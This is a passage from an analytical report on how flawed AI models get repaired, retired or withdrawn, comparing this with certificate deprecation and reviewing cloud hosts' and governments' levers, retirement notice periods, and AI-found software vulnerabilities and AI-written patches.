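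Old models may disappear sooner because new ones arrive so quickly. Kim cites trackers that put the typical life of a hosted model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24, which is a good reason to doubt estimates based on server software that stayed the same for years. But a new model often joins an old one instead of replacing it. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that, among release series where the number of models grew, the typical series ended with twice as many models as it started with. Some developers had added a second model to test the first.

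*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, also found groups of users who stayed with one model for a long time. Fast replacement will probably reduce flawed use, but it may do little to bring L to zero.

Fixing a model's behaviour is also less clear-cut than replacing a certificate, which either uses SHA-1 or doesn't. A repaired model may still give dangerous answers to some prompts, and its new filter may block harmless ones. Customers then have a reason to refuse the fix, one that website owners rarely had. Cryptography is still a reasonable guide to how customers respond to deadlines and defaults, but estimates based on it are probably too optimistic for private copies.

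### Who could force a fix

The measures that worked on the web have counterparts in AI:

| Web lever | AI counterpart | Who holds it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Cloud host stops serving a model | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller hosts | Fable 5 in June 2026, after a government order |
| Refusal | Download site removes a model | Hugging Face, Civitai | Civitai's 2025 ban, followed by re-uploads |
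| Refusal | App store rejects apps that use a flawed model | Apple, Google | Unclear |
| Defaults | Provider points an alias to a repaired model | Developers and hosts | Routine |
| Automatic updates | Program on the owner's computer fetches repaired weights | Makers of programs such as Ollama | Unclear |
| Forced expiry | Provider retires a snapshot | Developers and cloud hosts | Routine for old models |
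| Binding rules | Government orders a correction or withdrawal | US Commerce Department, European Commission | Commerce's June 2026 order |
| Purchasing | Contract requires fixes or withdrawal | Governments and large companies | Proposed, but use unclear |
| Advice | Warning on a model's page | Download sites and security companies | Common, but many flagged models remain in use |

Cloud hosts have the most useful power because they can act on snapshots and on open weights they serve, but they can't affect private copies. App stores could reach some private copies by rejecting apps that contain a flawed model, but they would first have to identify the model inside each app.

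If model-loading programs refused unsafe files, they would help careless owners more than they would stop determined ones, because owners can override their own software, unlike a website's owner, who can't override a visitor's browser. Nguyen and colleagues found that some developers had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code, even when the model had been flagged.

A patch that doesn't require retraining would remove one excuse for delay in fixing flaws that arise in derivative models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes one for fine-tuned models, using small Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

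Expiring snapshots are the clearest counterpart to short-lived certificates, but there is a serious argument against making them expire faster. Kim found that only 13% of projects moved late when OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring its Assistants interface, compared with 86% or more for several Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice. Some of the damage was hard to notice, as with a program that identified every dog as a golden retriever after losing its model. Kim recommends longer notice because it prevents broken software and loses providers few customers.

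Longer notice may suit an ordinary retirement, but it would leave a dangerous model running for months. A provider could immediately redirect requests for a dangerous model to a repaired version and keep the longer notice for harmless models. Customers' software would keep running, though its answers might change. Kim also suggests putting retirement warnings in the service's replies, because an email may go to a contractor who no longer works on the software.

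Researchers have another reason to object to expiry. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found 1,348 papers in which every closed model from a major company had since been shut down, so no one could repeat the experiments on those models through an official service. Giving researchers controlled access could keep some of these experiments repeatable without leaving a flawed model open to everyone.

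Purchasing contracts could settle these matters in advance. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes that the contracts include a formal withdrawal process, with a named person responsible for the system and a review afterwards. It warns that unless organisations that report their failures have some legal protection, those with the least to hide would be the most likely to take part.

### Whether AI can speed up the repairs

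AI can write the code for many of these changes, but most moves to a new model need very little code. In Kim's study, the typical change touched two files and added 14 lines, and 43% of the changes credited an AI coding assistant. Most of them still came late. These figures suggest that noticing the deadline and deciding to act take longer than writing the code. They don't show whether the assistants helped, because Kim didn't compare changes made with and without AI.

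AI could help more with large changes. Applications that used a custom-trained version of a retired model needed a median of 693 added lines of code, compared with six for those that only sent prompts. A coding assistant might save weeks of work on the larger job, but the owner would still have to test the new system and decide to install it.

Speeding up one step can create a backlog at the next, as the recent surge in AI-discovered software flaws shows. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch them. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a security company, found that only 9.8% of the project's findings had reached the people who maintain the software, and 202, or 0.8%, had a confirmed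 fix.

These figures may understate the number of repairs, because maintainers can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. They are also hard to check. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for not releasing more details. It also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

AI-written patches create more checking work. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* describes tests on six known flaws in which many patches failed, changed how the program behaved or added new flaws. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of what appears to be the same research. Six flaws are too few to establish a general failure rate, but the results are a good reason to review such patches before installing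 them.

Some organisations have started moving faster. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, switched to a two-week cycle for its stable updates because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found. They also describe a week of outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations, which suggested that rushed patches were breaking things.

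AI coding tools may also add to the backlog. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links them to more unresolved security problems and more components to update. Based on evidence from 2026, AI is likely to shorten the time it takes to produce a fix, but there is little sign yet that it shortens the half-life once the fix exists. It could if owners trusted AI agents to test and install fixes for them.
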